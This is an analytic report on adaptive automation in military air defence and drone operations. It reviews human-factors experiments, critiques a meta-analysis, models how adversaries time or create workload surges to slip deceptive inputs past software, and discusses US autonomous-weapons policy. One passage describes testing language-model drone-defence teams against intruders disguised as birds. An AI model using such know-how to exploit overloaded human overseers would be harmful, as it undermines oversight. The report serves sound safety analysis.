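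The results may not apply directly to real control rooms, because most participants were students with little training and the simulators were much simpler than the systems they represented. Many studies that measured awareness also did not specify whether they measured awareness of the situation or of what the automation was doing. These can differ. For example, an operator could know which tracked objects the automation was handling without knowing what those objects were about to do.

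### Changes started by the operator or by the system

Letting people choose when the automation switches might help if switching distracts them. Kidwell and others (2012) tested this with students who supervised several autonomous vehicles. In one condition, participants set the level of automation themselves. In the other, the system set it according to their performance. Participants who controlled the level reported higher workload, but they also detected more changes and were more confident in their decisions. Kidwell's team suggest that choosing the level kept participants involved in the task and made the system easier to predict.

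As Rouse expected when he argued that aids should start themselves, managing the automation added to workload. The better change detection is harder to reconcile with his argument, because it suggests that managing the automation also helped people stay aware of everything else. However, the participants must have had time to change the level, and an officer with 34 tracks might not have that time.

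In a hybrid scheme, either the operator or the system can change how work is divided between them. Li and others (2013) tested one with students who moved a simulated robot arm into position, as an astronaut might when handling a payload. Automation could help the operator avoid collisions and follow a path, either by giving guidance or by taking control. The system could change the division of work when the operator's performance dropped, and the operator could command changes or override the system's. They compared the hybrid scheme with three others: a fixed division of work, changes made only by the operator, and changes made only by the system.

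Overall, participants performed better with the hybrid and reported lower workload, but they preferred changes they had commanded to those the system triggered. They felt more in control when they commanded the changes, and the system's changes were sometimes unexpected and confusing. The hybrid therefore works partly by letting people act before the system triggers a change, and it can still surprise them when they don't.

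The US Army has tested a system that offers to take over tasks but leaves the decision to the pilot. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, recruited 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Each aviator did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: turning off warning lights, retuning radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks.

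A computer model estimated workload from the combination of active tasks, so the system did not need measurements from the pilot. When the estimate crossed an upper threshold, the system selected the task whose automation would reduce workload the most. In a voluntary handoff, the switch for that task turned red and the pilot chose whether to press it. In a forced handoff, the system took over the task and the pilot could not take it back. A panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds in half of the ten-minute sessions and was hidden in the other half.

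The researchers paused the simulation to ask about the present state of the display (perception), the wider state of the tasks (comprehension) and what would happen next (projection). These are the average scores:

| Condition | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel hidden, forced handoff | 62 percent | 70 percent | 21 percent |
| Panel hidden, voluntary handoff | 51 percent | 85 percent | 36 percent |
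| Panel visible, forced handoff | 66 percent | 57 percent | 72 percent |
| Panel visible, voluntary handoff | 60 percent | 82 percent | 54 percent |

Comprehension averaged about 84 percent with voluntary handoffs and 64 percent with forced ones. Perception was lower with voluntary handoffs, at about 56 percent compared with 64 percent, and the pilots may have spent time deciding about switches instead of looking at the display. Their ratings on the NASA workload questionnaire stayed between 60 and 62 out of 100 and did not differ significantly between conditions.

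One of the comprehension questions asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round. A pilot who had pressed the switches would find this easier to answer, so some of the advantage may come from remembering the automation better rather than understanding the situation better.

Vogl and colleagues also conclude that the visible panel raised workload and weakened projection, and they recommend hiding it by default during operations. But their averages show projection more than twice as high with the panel visible. The researchers added minus signs to the multitasking and warning-light scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. When those signs are reversed, the averages for both tasks also favour the visible panel. Either the table or the interpretation must be wrong, and until the Army resolves this, the study is a poor reason to hide the automation's reasoning from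 pilots.

Because every condition in this experiment used adaptive automation, the results can help designers choose between kinds of handoff, but they cannot show that adaptive automation is better than fixed automation or no automation.

### When the automation is wrong

The machine in the Army study was deliberately imperfect, performing tracking at about 85 percent and the other tasks at about 80 percent, roughly the level of a novice or slightly better. While the machine was doing the fuel task, pilots spent about 13 percent of their time looking at that task when handoffs were voluntary, compared with 26 percent when they were not. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-placed trust, but the trust questionnaire showed no significant difference between the two kinds of handoff, and pilots who look less also check less for the machine's mistakes.

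People seem to check automation least when it is usually right. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman that shows this in a simulated ground battle. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One form of automation listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the choice to the participant. Other forms recommended a choice by ranking all the pairings, giving the best three or naming only the best one.

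When the advice was correct, recommendations improved accuracy more than plain information did and also sped up decisions. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three forms of recommendation but not with plain information. It fell further when the automation was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent. Participants with the more reliable system had less reason to check each recommendation, so they were more likely to follow a bad one.

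In an older experiment closer to the work of our warfare officer, Crocoll and Coury (1990) had participants identify and engage aircraft in an air-defence task. Imperfect automation did more harm when it recommended an identity for the aircraft than when it only gave information about the aircraft's status. In a later study of a simulated life-support system, Manzey and others (2008) found that students followed wrong advice in about half of the cases where they could have.

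A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues used 18 studies to examine the effects of the "degree of automation", which is higher when the machine does more of a task and when it handles later stages, such as choosing and carrying out an action. According to O'Hara and Higgins, the analysis found that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. The harm becomes serious beyond a certain degree.

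When automation frees some of people's attention, they use it for other work, which is why participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment noticed more changes on the map. This is a benefit as long as the automation works correctly. When it fails, the same people are no longer closely following the task it took over and are slower to notice the failure.

A takeover raises the degree of automation during a surge in workload, when the officer has the least attention left to monitor the system. The trade-off therefore applies to adaptive automation while the machine is doing the task. Supporters hope the periods of manual work between takeovers will keep people alert enough to compensate.

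O'Hara and Higgins found only one experiment that specifically tested this hope. In a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, nonprofessional participants flew a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. For one group, the system did all the monitoring. The other two groups had to take over the monitoring for a period, and one of them returned it to the system only if they did it badly. When the system later malfunctioned, participants who had done some monitoring by hand were about 66 percent better at detecting the malfunction.

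This result is encouraging, but the benefit came from giving people a task to do, which on a warship would happen during quiet hours, not during an attack. The manual periods also began on a fixed schedule, so a navy might get much the same benefit by requiring officers to identify tracks by hand for part of every watch.

### What the pooled results are worth

Johnson's meta-analysis of 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 appears to give a clear overall answer. It expresses each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between the adaptive and comparison groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, corrected for small samples.

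| Outcome | Average effect | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, no figures given |

Positive values mean better results with adaptive automation. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.35 means about 64 percent of people using adaptive automation would perform better than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

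However, the methods do not justify much confidence in these numbers. The paper does not list the 35 studies, so nobody can check the selection or repeat the calculation. The promised statistics on how much the results varied between studies are missing. All three published intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which would be surprising for different outcomes measured in different sets of studies.

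The references also show signs of carelessness. The text relies on studies by Park and by Wang that are missing from the reference list. A 2004 paper by Kaber and Endsley appears under the title of the 1999 article in *Ergonomics*. Several links carry a tag showing that they came from ChatGPT, which is a reason to check the references but doesn't make them false.

Johnson's averages combine comparisons with static automation and comparisons with manual work, and she counts systems in which the user changes the level of automation as adaptive. The averages therefore could not be used to answer the main question even if the records were perfect. If adaptive automation lowers workload compared with manual work and raises it compared with static automation, as O'Hara and Higgins believe, the average depends on how many studies of each kind went into it. An effect of 0.50 could come mostly from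 studies that compared adaptive automation with manual work.

Johnson also reports that triggers based on the operator's state gave the largest gains and those based on performance the smallest, but gives no figures for either. The main results point in the same direction as the individual experiments, in which automation often helped overloaded operators, but the effect sizes are best left out of decisions about real systems.

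### Experiments without an adversary

In 14 of the 17 experiments compared here, tasks moved between people and machines during the work, or people could move them. The other three, by Rovira, by Crocoll and Coury, and by Manzey, tested fixed automation that was sometimes wrong. As far as the published accounts show, none of the 17 included an adversary who tried to deceive the automation.

Many of the experiments included enemies, but only as objects for the participant to find. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, an enemy target was a red triangle and an unknown target was yellow. The Dutch naval scenarios probably came closest to real deception, since smugglers have reason to look like ordinary traffic. These scenarios contained many ambiguous tracks, but de Greef and Arciszewski do not describe any attempt to exploit weaknesses in the ship's software.

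These studies cannot be used to estimate how often a takeover would go wrong in an attack. When researchers make automation imperfect, they usually keep its reliability constant, as Rovira's team did at 80 and 60 percent. An enemy would try to cause errors at the moment of the attack, when a workload trigger is also most likely to activate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the ship's software mislabels one track in 50 in ordinary traffic and one in five when an enemy is disguising its aircraft. If the software takes over 14 tracks in a surge, it will mislabel an average of about 0.3 in ordinary traffic and 2.8 when aircraft are disguised. An experiment that used only the ordinary error rate would underestimate mislabelled tracks by a factor of ten when aircraft are disguised. The harm from these errors depends on whether an overloaded officer would have labelled the same tracks correctly,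 which these experiments did not measure either.

The usual measures of success could also fail to reveal the automation's errors. If the machine labels six disguised attackers as airliners, the officer has six fewer aircraft to monitor closely. Rated workload would fall, the officer would have more time to notice changes elsewhere on the screen, and trust in the automation might rise. Unless the researchers also checked the labels against each aircraft's true identity, they would record the automation's takeover of the task as a success.

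## The argument that the human is removed when deception is likeliest

Experiments without an adversary cannot resolve the main military objection to adaptive automation, which concerns deceptive inputs. These are sensor data that an adversary has shaped so that the defender misses or misidentifies an object. For example, an attacker may fly along a civil air lane and transmit a civil identity code, or use a decoy that looks like a missile on radar.

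The objection has five premises:

1. Takeovers happen in surges.
2. Deceptive inputs are more common in surges than in calm periods.
3. The work that the machine takes over includes judging those inputs.
4. The machine alone is easier to deceive than a person.
5. An overloaded person would still have caught some of the deceptive inputs.

If all five are true, the system moves the judgement of tracks from the officer to the software just when an enemy is most likely to be deceiving that software. The deception may then succeed more often than if the officer had struggled on without help.

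### A case with 1,000 inputs

A hypothetical example shows how much each premise matters. Suppose a ship receives 1,000 inputs. Of the 800 that arrive in calm periods, two (0.25 percent) are deceptive. Of the 200 that arrive in surges, eight (4 percent) are deceptive. An unhurried officer detects a deceptive input with probability 0.8, an overloaded officer with 0.4, and the machine alone with 0.2.

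If the officer judges everything, the expected number of detections is 2 × 0.8 in calm periods plus 8 × 0.4 in surges, or 4.8 of the 10 deceptive inputs. If the machine takes over all the judging in surges, the expected number is 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2, or 3.2, which is a third lower.

The navy could truthfully report that a person had reviewed 80 percent of all inputs, even though that person would have reviewed only 20 percent of the deceptive ones.

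The loss follows a simple formula:

loss = deceptive inputs in surges × (overloaded officer's detection rate − machine's detection rate)

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Detections if the officer judges everything | Detections if the machine judges in surges | Effect of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 3.2 | −1.6 |
| Deception equally common in calm and surges | 7.2 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
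| Machine detects 0.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Machine detects 0.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 | +1.6 |
| Overloaded officer detects 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |

The size of the effect depends on how much of the deception occurs during surges. Whether the takeover helps or harms depends on how the machine compares with an overloaded officer, and the loss disappears once the machine's rate reaches 0.4. The unhurried officer's rate of 0.8 does not affect the loss, although people who defend human judgement often have an unhurried officer in mind.

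Fixed automation that judged every input at all times would detect only 2 of the 10. The argument therefore favours an officer who keeps the work over adaptive automation, but it also favours adaptive automation over fixed automation.

These figures leave out the 192 honest inputs that arrive in surges. If an overloaded officer mislabelled 10 percent of them and the machine 2 percent, the takeover would prevent about 15 ordinary errors but cause 1.6 missed deceptions. It would be worthwhile unless a missed deception did at least about ten times as much harm as an ordinary error. That much harm seems likely if the deceptive input is a disguised missile, and less likely if it is a smuggler's boat.

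### Takeovers and surges

A trigger that measures task load makes the first premise true almost by definition, because it responds to surges in load. Triggers that measure performance can also follow the load. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the automation came on in every adaptive mission with the hard radio task. But it also came on in most of the adaptive missions with the easy radio task, perhaps because the researchers kept the participants' other tasks demanding throughout.

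Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a similar link for submarines. A sailor who runs the combat control system would also monitor cybersecurity alerts from nearly a thousand networked devices. Software would estimate the crew's load from data the submarine already records. More than 15 contacts (other vessels the crew is tracking), a torpedo in the water or three manoeuvres within an hour would each count as high load. As the load rose, the software would handle more alerts itself and show the sailor only the riskiest. The system is a concept. Its designers' central claim, which they call a hypothesis, is that such data predict how well people review alerts.

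One objection is that inaccurate triggers also cause takeovers in calm periods. The earlier hypothetical detector, which caught 80 percent of overload and gave false alarms in 10 percent of normal moments, produced more than half of its takeovers while the officer was coping. But an overloaded moment was still eight times as likely as a normal one to lead to a takeover, which is enough for the premise. False takeovers also reduce detection more, because they replace an unhurried officer who would have detected 80 percent of deceptive inputs with a machine that detects 20 percent. That is a drop of 60 percentage points, compared with 20 when the officer is overloaded.

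Operators also exercise less judgement during a surge under any design. The Dutch sailors in de Greef and Arciszewski's study left distant tracks unidentified when they had too much to do, even though the automation had not taken over any tasks. A fair comparison is between the automation and an officer who is already cutting corners, so the invented case gives the overloaded officer a rate of only 0.4.

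### Waiting for a surge and causing one

An adversary can time the deception for a surge that has another cause, such as heavy civilian traffic, or create a surge with decoys and hide the real attack among them. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, make the same distinction in cybersecurity. Passive attackers slip past operators who are already distracted, while proactive attackers flood operators with feints to control where their attention goes.

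An adversary who waits has reason to prefer a surge, but some deception works better in calm periods. A false navigation signal that slowly draws a drone off course needs time and an operator who has stopped looking closely. Conklin and colleagues treat the crew's workload and the submarine's exposure to cyberattack separately because the two can move in opposite directions. During routine communications, the crew has little to do but the submarine is connected to outside networks. When it is evading a torpedo with no outside connection, the crew is overloaded but an intruder has little chance to get in. They do argue that an intrusion would do the most damage when the crew is busiest, but the second premise is about how often deception happens, not how much harm it does.

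The premise that deception is likeliest during a surge is much stronger if an adversary causes the surge. A decoy that the software labels as a missile is a deceptive input, so a surge made of decoys must contain more deception than a calm period. However, a decoy does harm by wasting the attention and ammunition of a defender who takes it seriously, whereas a disguised attacker succeeds when the defender mistakes it for something harmless.

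Huang and Zhu built a mathematical model of feints. Alerts arrive one after another, some from feints and some from real attacks, and the operator cannot tell them apart without inspecting them. Each new alert cuts short the inspection of the last. They assume that the probability of a correct decision rises in steps with inspection time, so a faster stream of alerts makes the operator less accurate even though each feint is harmless. In their numerical results, the risk grew with the product of the arrival rate and the inspection time needed for a good decision.

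Huang and Zhu then added software that highlights only some of the alerts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alert arrives every ten seconds, and that the operator recognises a real attack with probability 0.3 after ten seconds of inspection, 0.8 after 20 and 0.9 after 30. Inspecting every alert then catches 30 percent of real attacks. Inspecting every second alert catches 40 percent, because the operator sees half of the attacks and recognises 80 percent of those. Inspecting every third alert catches 30 percent again. Huang and Zhu found a similar optimum in their own case study and named it the "law of rational risk-reduction inattention".

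This result supports the premise that flooding works but weakens the wider argument, because keeping some inputs from an overloaded person can improve detection overall. In the model, however, an alert that nobody inspects stays labelled "unknown". A machine that takes over identification may label the same input "neutral", which leaves nobody a reason to return to it. The model also cannot replace records of real attacks, which would show how often deception and surges coincide. Military history offers some evidence of this.

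Training may not solve the problem. *RADAMS* (2021), a later paper on feints, classifies limited attention as an innate human vulnerability, unlike ignorance of security rules, which short-term training can reduce.

#### Why a predictable threshold matters

An adversary who has found a disguise that the software accepts would normally also have to get it past the officer. If the system predictably hands the task to the software above a certain load, the adversary can try to bring about that load and so remove the officer's check. Without such a rule, extra load would still make the officer less accurate, but the adversary could not know by how much, and the effect differs from one officer to the next. The threshold and software, by contrast, may be the same on many ships.

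Keeping the threshold secret offers limited protection because the adversary does not need the exact number. It may be enough to know that more load means less human judgement, and the adversary could learn this from how the defender reacts over repeated encounters.

Designers can try to use measures of load that an adversary cannot influence. Conklin and colleagues exclude how fast the display changes and the volume of non-cyber alerts, partly for this reason. But they later list "the alert volume itself" among the inputs to their estimate of the crew's capacity, and they keep the number of contacts, which an enemy could raise with decoys. This problem is hard to avoid because in a battle the enemy creates much of the load that the system is supposed to measure.

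An adversary who causes a surge of tracks also warns the defender that something is wrong. An officer might respond by treating every new track with suspicion, but a rule based only on workload would take the tracks away from the officer.

### Whether the machine takes over the judging

The definition of adaptive automation does not require the machine to take over the judging of inputs, but the Dutch naval design hands over identification, and the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues automated target identification. Other systems influence judgement less directly. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) describes software that ranks approaching drones by how dangerous they appear and passes the ranking to an automatic controller or a person. Even if the person keeps the authority to decide about every drone, in a large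 swarm they might never reach the ones at the bottom of the list.

Designers could instead have the machine take over the radio and the helicopter. If this left the officer enough time to judge every input with a detection rate of 0.8, the officer would detect 8 of the 10 deceptive inputs in the invented case. The same trigger would then raise detections from 4.8 to 8 instead of lowering them to 3.2.

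This will not always be possible, because judging tracks is a large part of the work in a command centre. In the earlier example, 16 hostile tracks alone required 384 seconds of work every 300 seconds, so the officer would still be overloaded even if every other task were removed.

A compromise is to hand over only some of the tracks. Suppose the machine takes 14 of 34, and the officer, no longer overloaded, detects deception in the other 20 at a rate of 0.8. If deceptive inputs were spread randomly across the tracks, 41 percent of them would go to the machine, which detects them at a rate of only 0.2. The combined detection rate in the surge would be 0.59 × 0.8 + 0.41 × 0.2, or about 0.55, compared with 0.4 for the officer alone.

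But deceptive inputs are not scattered at random. A disguise is meant to make a track look harmless, and the machine takes the tracks that look harmless. If all the disguised attackers were among its 14, the detection rate would fall to 0.2. In general, if *d* is the share of deceptive inputs that goes to the machine, then

detection rate = 0.8 × (1 − *d*) + 0.2 × *d* = 0.8 − 0.6*d*

The rate equals the officer's 0.4 when *d* is two-thirds, so with these numbers a partial takeover reduces detections only if the machine receives more than two-thirds of the deceptive inputs. That depends on how the system selects tracks and how well the enemy has guessed the method. Giving the machine the easiest tracks harms the officer's awareness least in ordinary traffic, but it may be the most dangerous choice against a disguised enemy.

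### Whether the machine is easier to deceive

The best-developed evidence for the fourth premise concerns drone navigation. In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits false satellite signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. Many automatic defences compare the receiver with other sensors and raise an alarm if they disagree. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) explains that an attacker who has compromised enough sensors can avoid detection by adding small errors that build up over time. In its model, a drone that calculates it is flying north may actually be moving north, northeast or northwest. A more abrupt deviation would set off the alarm, but the small ones can eventually take the drone far off its route.

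Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, describe a related weakness they call brittleness. An uncrewed boat with a fouled propeller might increase engine power to keep to its schedule. From outside, it would seem to be working normally until it reached its limits and suddenly failed. Their essay is an argument by defence contractor staff and has no experimental data, but it explains why an automatic system's good record in ordinary conditions may give no warning of how it will fail.

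Researchers have begun to test language models in a similar way. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) describes simulations in which teams of large language models defend an area against intruding drones. One version added a bird and two civilian drones to each episode, flying inward like intruders so that their movement would not give them away. Another version kept the same starting positions but showed each real intruder as a picture of a drone built from a taxidermy bird. Only the intruders' appearance differs between the two versions, so comparing them can isolate the effect of the disguise. Most tests of classifiers measure only whether a model can tell a bird from a drone. The paper suggests that a modern model may do this easily and still struggle with a drone disguised as a bird.

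Some automatic detectors, however, perform very well. *Artificial Intelligence-Based GPS Spoofing Detection and Implementation* reports a detection rate above 92 percent and a false alarm rate below 4 percent, with a decision in less than a millisecond. In the invented case, a detector this good would outperform even the unhurried officer, and the takeover would raise detections from 4.8 to about 9.

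The detector's 92 percent success rate applies to the mix of attacks in the test data. An enemy would presumably choose a kind of attack that the detector misses. If the missed 8 percent have something in common, the detector's success against the rest offers little protection. People also miss some kinds of attack, but they differ from one another, and an enemy cannot rehearse against the officer on duty as easily as against a copy of the software.

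A harder objection is that people sometimes do better only because they have more information. In the earlier example of six attackers disguised as airliners, the officer was suspicious because the coastguard had said no such flights were due. A machine with the same flight schedule could make the same inference. DeepSIM, a system cited in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), detects spoofing by matching images with satellite pictures, much as a person might compare a camera view with a map. An officer who sees only the software's labels has no independent information and is as easy to deceive as the software.

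Whether machines are easier to deceive than people depends on the kind of deception, how recent the software is, and what the person can see that the machine cannot.

### What overloaded people still catch

In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could help detect spoofed drones. A drone's camera shows where it really is, while the map shows where its GPS receiver places it. If the camera shows a coastline and the map shows a city, the GPS position is false. The researchers concluded that using people to make this comparison was viable. They found two main strategies for making it, and neither led to the right answer significantly more often than the other.

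In the team's experiment, 36 participants each supervised three simulated drones in one 18-minute mission and six in another. They had to steer the drones around hazards and count road intersections in the camera images. They occasionally received a warning that a particular drone might be under attack, and had to decide whether it was. About half of the warnings were false. The participants, who had no earlier training in detecting spoofing, recognised 78 percent of the real attacks and 84 percent of the false alarms.

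Doubling the number of drones clearly worsened the rest of the participants' work, raising the average damage from hazards from 9.6 to 31.4. But it had no significant effect on how often they were right about spoofing. This is the best support for the fifth premise, because busier people detected the deception about as well as less busy ones.

This support is limited because the warning told participants when to look and at which drone. In a surge, an officer has no such warning about an input that has already fooled the software. The spoofed drones also turned at least 30 degrees off course, so people were useful in this experiment against abrupt attacks, whereas the main argument for involving them is that automatic checks miss gradual ones. Other work may also have competed with detection, since participants who spent more time counting intersections tended to make fewer correct decisions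 about spoofing, although the correlation was weak.

Elfar and colleagues analysed 641 location checks from 36 participants. The error rate was 15 percent when people compared road patterns, about 19 percent when they used landmarks and about 20 percent for terrain. The researchers then modelled how the features of a place affect the probability of a correct check, but they left out the operator's current workload and skill, so the model cannot show how fast accuracy falls as an operator becomes overloaded.

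Stutts (2020), in *Human Performance in Cyber-Vulnerable Highly Automated Unmanned Aerial Systems*, found that task loading did affect how accurately people responded to cyber events while controlling drones. They also took significantly longer to respond to these events. But task loading in this dissertation meant whether people took an active part in control or only supervised, so the result does not directly contradict the experiment with three and six drones, which changed the amount of work.

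#### Noticing without a warning

A radar experiment comes closer to conditions on a warship. In *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks*, Fox, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) had 29 people watch a display loosely modelled on the Aegis display. Participants followed two, four or six hostile tracks, with or without hundreds of friendly ones. About every 30 seconds a hostile track disappeared for one to four seconds, as it might under radar jamming, and participants had to press a pedal when they noticed.

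Participants detected 96.5 percent of the jamming events with two hostile tracks, 89.5 percent with four and 78.3 percent with six. They detected 96.3 percent when the display had no friendly tracks and 79.7 percent when it did. In another condition, participants also had to report which parts of the screen contained hostile tracks. Their detection accuracy stayed about the same, at 89.5 percent compared with 88 percent, but their average response time rose from 0.70 to 1.08 seconds. The combined task always came in the last session, so practice may have hidden some of the harm.

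The decline from 96.5 to 78.3 percent is substantial, but even the busiest participants caught most of the events. The number of friendly tracks rose with the number of hostile ones, from 498 to 994, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. Participants also knew what to look for and that it would happen often. A red circle that vanishes is probably much easier to notice than a neutral-looking aircraft slightly too far from its air lane.

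People do far worse when they have no particular reason to look. Parasuraman and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Durlach in which people watched for icons changing position on a military map. They noticed 79 percent of the changes normally and 37 percent when something else on the screen, such as a closing window, distracted them. In the Parasuraman group's own experiment, participants noticed 36 percent of map changes with the easy radio task and 27 percent with the hard one, though no one had tried to hide any of the changes in either experiment.

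The experiments fit together if detection has two parts:

chance of catching a deceptive input = chance of looking at it × chance of judging it correctly

The overloaded officer's rate of 0.4 could mean that they look at half of the deceptive inputs and judge 80 percent of those correctly. The drone experiment mostly measured how accurately people judged the inputs they looked at, which held up under load. The radar and map experiments mostly measured what share of the inputs people looked at, which fell. An officer with 34 tracks may therefore judge a suspicious aircraft quite well only if they get to it.

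Long periods of overload may further reduce the chance that a human looks. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67 percent of them. Overloaded analysts learn to ignore whole categories of alerts that are usually harmless. If an enemy disguises an attack as one of these alerts, the chance that a human detects it might be close to zero. Cowen and Williams add that people under high workload are prone to errors such as confirmation bias, in which they favour evidence for what they already believe.

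#### When the errors differ

The break-even point at 0.4 applies when the machine replaces the officer. If both judged the same input, the officer could still catch deceptions that an equally accurate machine missed. Suppose each detects deception with probability 0.4 and their errors are independent. Both then miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so together they detect it with probability 0.64. Removing the officer lowers the detection rate to 0.4.

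SERC, a US systems engineering research centre, describes a project based on this idea, in which the person and the machine learn to cover each other's weaknesses after a cyberattack. The benefit disappears if both rely on the same false data, or if the officer accepts the machine's label without checking it. Checking an input twice also takes time, and the officer has the least time during a surge.

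Direct evidence on people facing deception is still limited. Taylor (2025) observes in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* that research on spoofing has focused on technical defences and often neglected the people involved. Taylor exposed student pilots to spoofing in a simulated Cessna and measured their workload after the flight, and describes the study as a first step.

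### How well the premises stand

The first premise, that automation takes over tasks when workload is high, is established for triggers that respond to task load. The second, that deception is likeliest at those times, is established for an adversary who causes the surge in workload, because the decoys are themselves deceptive. It is plausible for an adversary who waits for a surge, but whether it holds depends on the kind of deception, and models cannot supply the missing data on how often deception occurs.

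The third premise depends on how the system is designed. A navy can decide that the machine will never judge whether a track is hostile, although this may reduce officers' workload less. Which tracks the machine takes over matters as much as how many, because a machine that is given whatever looks harmless will tend to be given the disguised attackers.

The fourth and fifth premises need better data. Researchers have measured machines on one set of attacks and people on another, so comparing the GPS detector's 92 percent with the drone experiment's 78 percent does not establish which would do better on a warship. A useful experiment would test both premises by giving the same deceptive inputs to the machine, to rested officers and to overloaded ones, without telling the officers where to look. It would also record which inputs each missed, to determine whether their errors overlap.

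Until someone does this, the argument is a good reason to test a takeover against deception before relying on it in combat. It does not show that takeovers generally make deception more successful, because an overloaded officer might never examine the disguised track, which would leave the ship no better protected than if a machine had mislabeled it.

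## Saturation attacks in air defence and drone operations

Most air defences in service have automatic modes that a crew selects or doctrine prescribes, with no workload trigger. Aegis warships and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system against aircraft and missiles, both work this way. During an attack, the software does much of the identifying and may also fire, much as if adaptive automation had taken over. Past engagements can therefore show how people and software perform under attack, but not whether a workload trigger would activate at the wrong times.

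These modes exist largely because of saturation attacks, in which more threats arrive at once than the defence can handle one by one. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes 60 seconds to get from 24 kilometres away to 6 kilometres, the last point at which the ship in the earlier example could engage it. An officer who needs 12 seconds to check and approve each engagement can approve five in that time. If eight missiles arrive together and a person must approve every shot, three get through.

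### What US policy allows

Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets with no further action from an operator. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The same applies to a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Our ship would count as autonomous if it left the choice of targets to the officer at nine tracks but chose them itself at 34, whatever triggered the change.

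The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, including certain defences against saturation attacks. A weapon qualifies if it meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it.
- It selects and engages materiel, which means equipment.
- Its purpose is local defence, to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks.
- It protects an installation with personnel, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board.

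The weapon can be some distance from what it protects, because the exemption includes networked defence. Another exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, even when there is no saturation attack. Limiting targets to materiel may protect people less than it seems to, because an aircraft is equipment whether or not it has a crew. The wording would not obviously prevent a weapon from engaging a piloted aircraft that it had misclassified as a missile.

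The exemption removes only the review by senior officials, who would otherwise have to verify that the testing covered possible enemy action. The weapon must still leave people with "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also still needs a legal review, trained operators, and realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The directive lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, so developers cannot leave deception out of the testing. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon for any purpose the exemption doesn't cover.

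Under the directive, supervision means that operators can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. This is close to the VETO level in de Greef and Arciszewski's design, because the machine goes ahead unless somebody objects. The directive sets no minimum time for objecting and no maximum number of engagements per operator. If eight missiles are in the air and each engagement takes 12 seconds to consider, the operator could stop any of the eight engagements but would have time to consider only five.

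A Defense Department official described the policy differently in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". If "in the loop" means that a person approves each target, the directive does not require it, since an operator-supervised weapon can select and engage targets without further input once activated.

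Adaptive automation that takes over only identification would probably not need the senior review. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if its software acquires, tracks, identifies and prioritises potential targets but the operator still selects which to engage. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, whether or not there is a saturation attack. The officer on our ship could therefore formally select every target using labels that no person had checked.

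A workload trigger might still lead to extra testing. After a weapon passes its initial operational tests, the Pentagon's testing office can require further tests of any new operating state. If designers change how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need retesting. A rule that switches the ship to an automatic mode when the track count rises would be such a change.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

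*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The Pentagon had still not published a new version in late September, according to *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란* in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. It is unclear whether the department had issued an update without publishing it, or has issued one since.

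It is therefore unclear whether the revision exists or whether it changes the exemption for saturation attacks. The memorandum does not mention that exemption or order any change to it. It calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are robust and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The Pentagon could keep, widen or narrow the exemption and claim to be following these instructions.

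*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and commands other weapons, as well as the drone or missile that hits them. A ship's combat management system would then count if it could both select and engage targets, but software that only labelled tracks for an officer might not.

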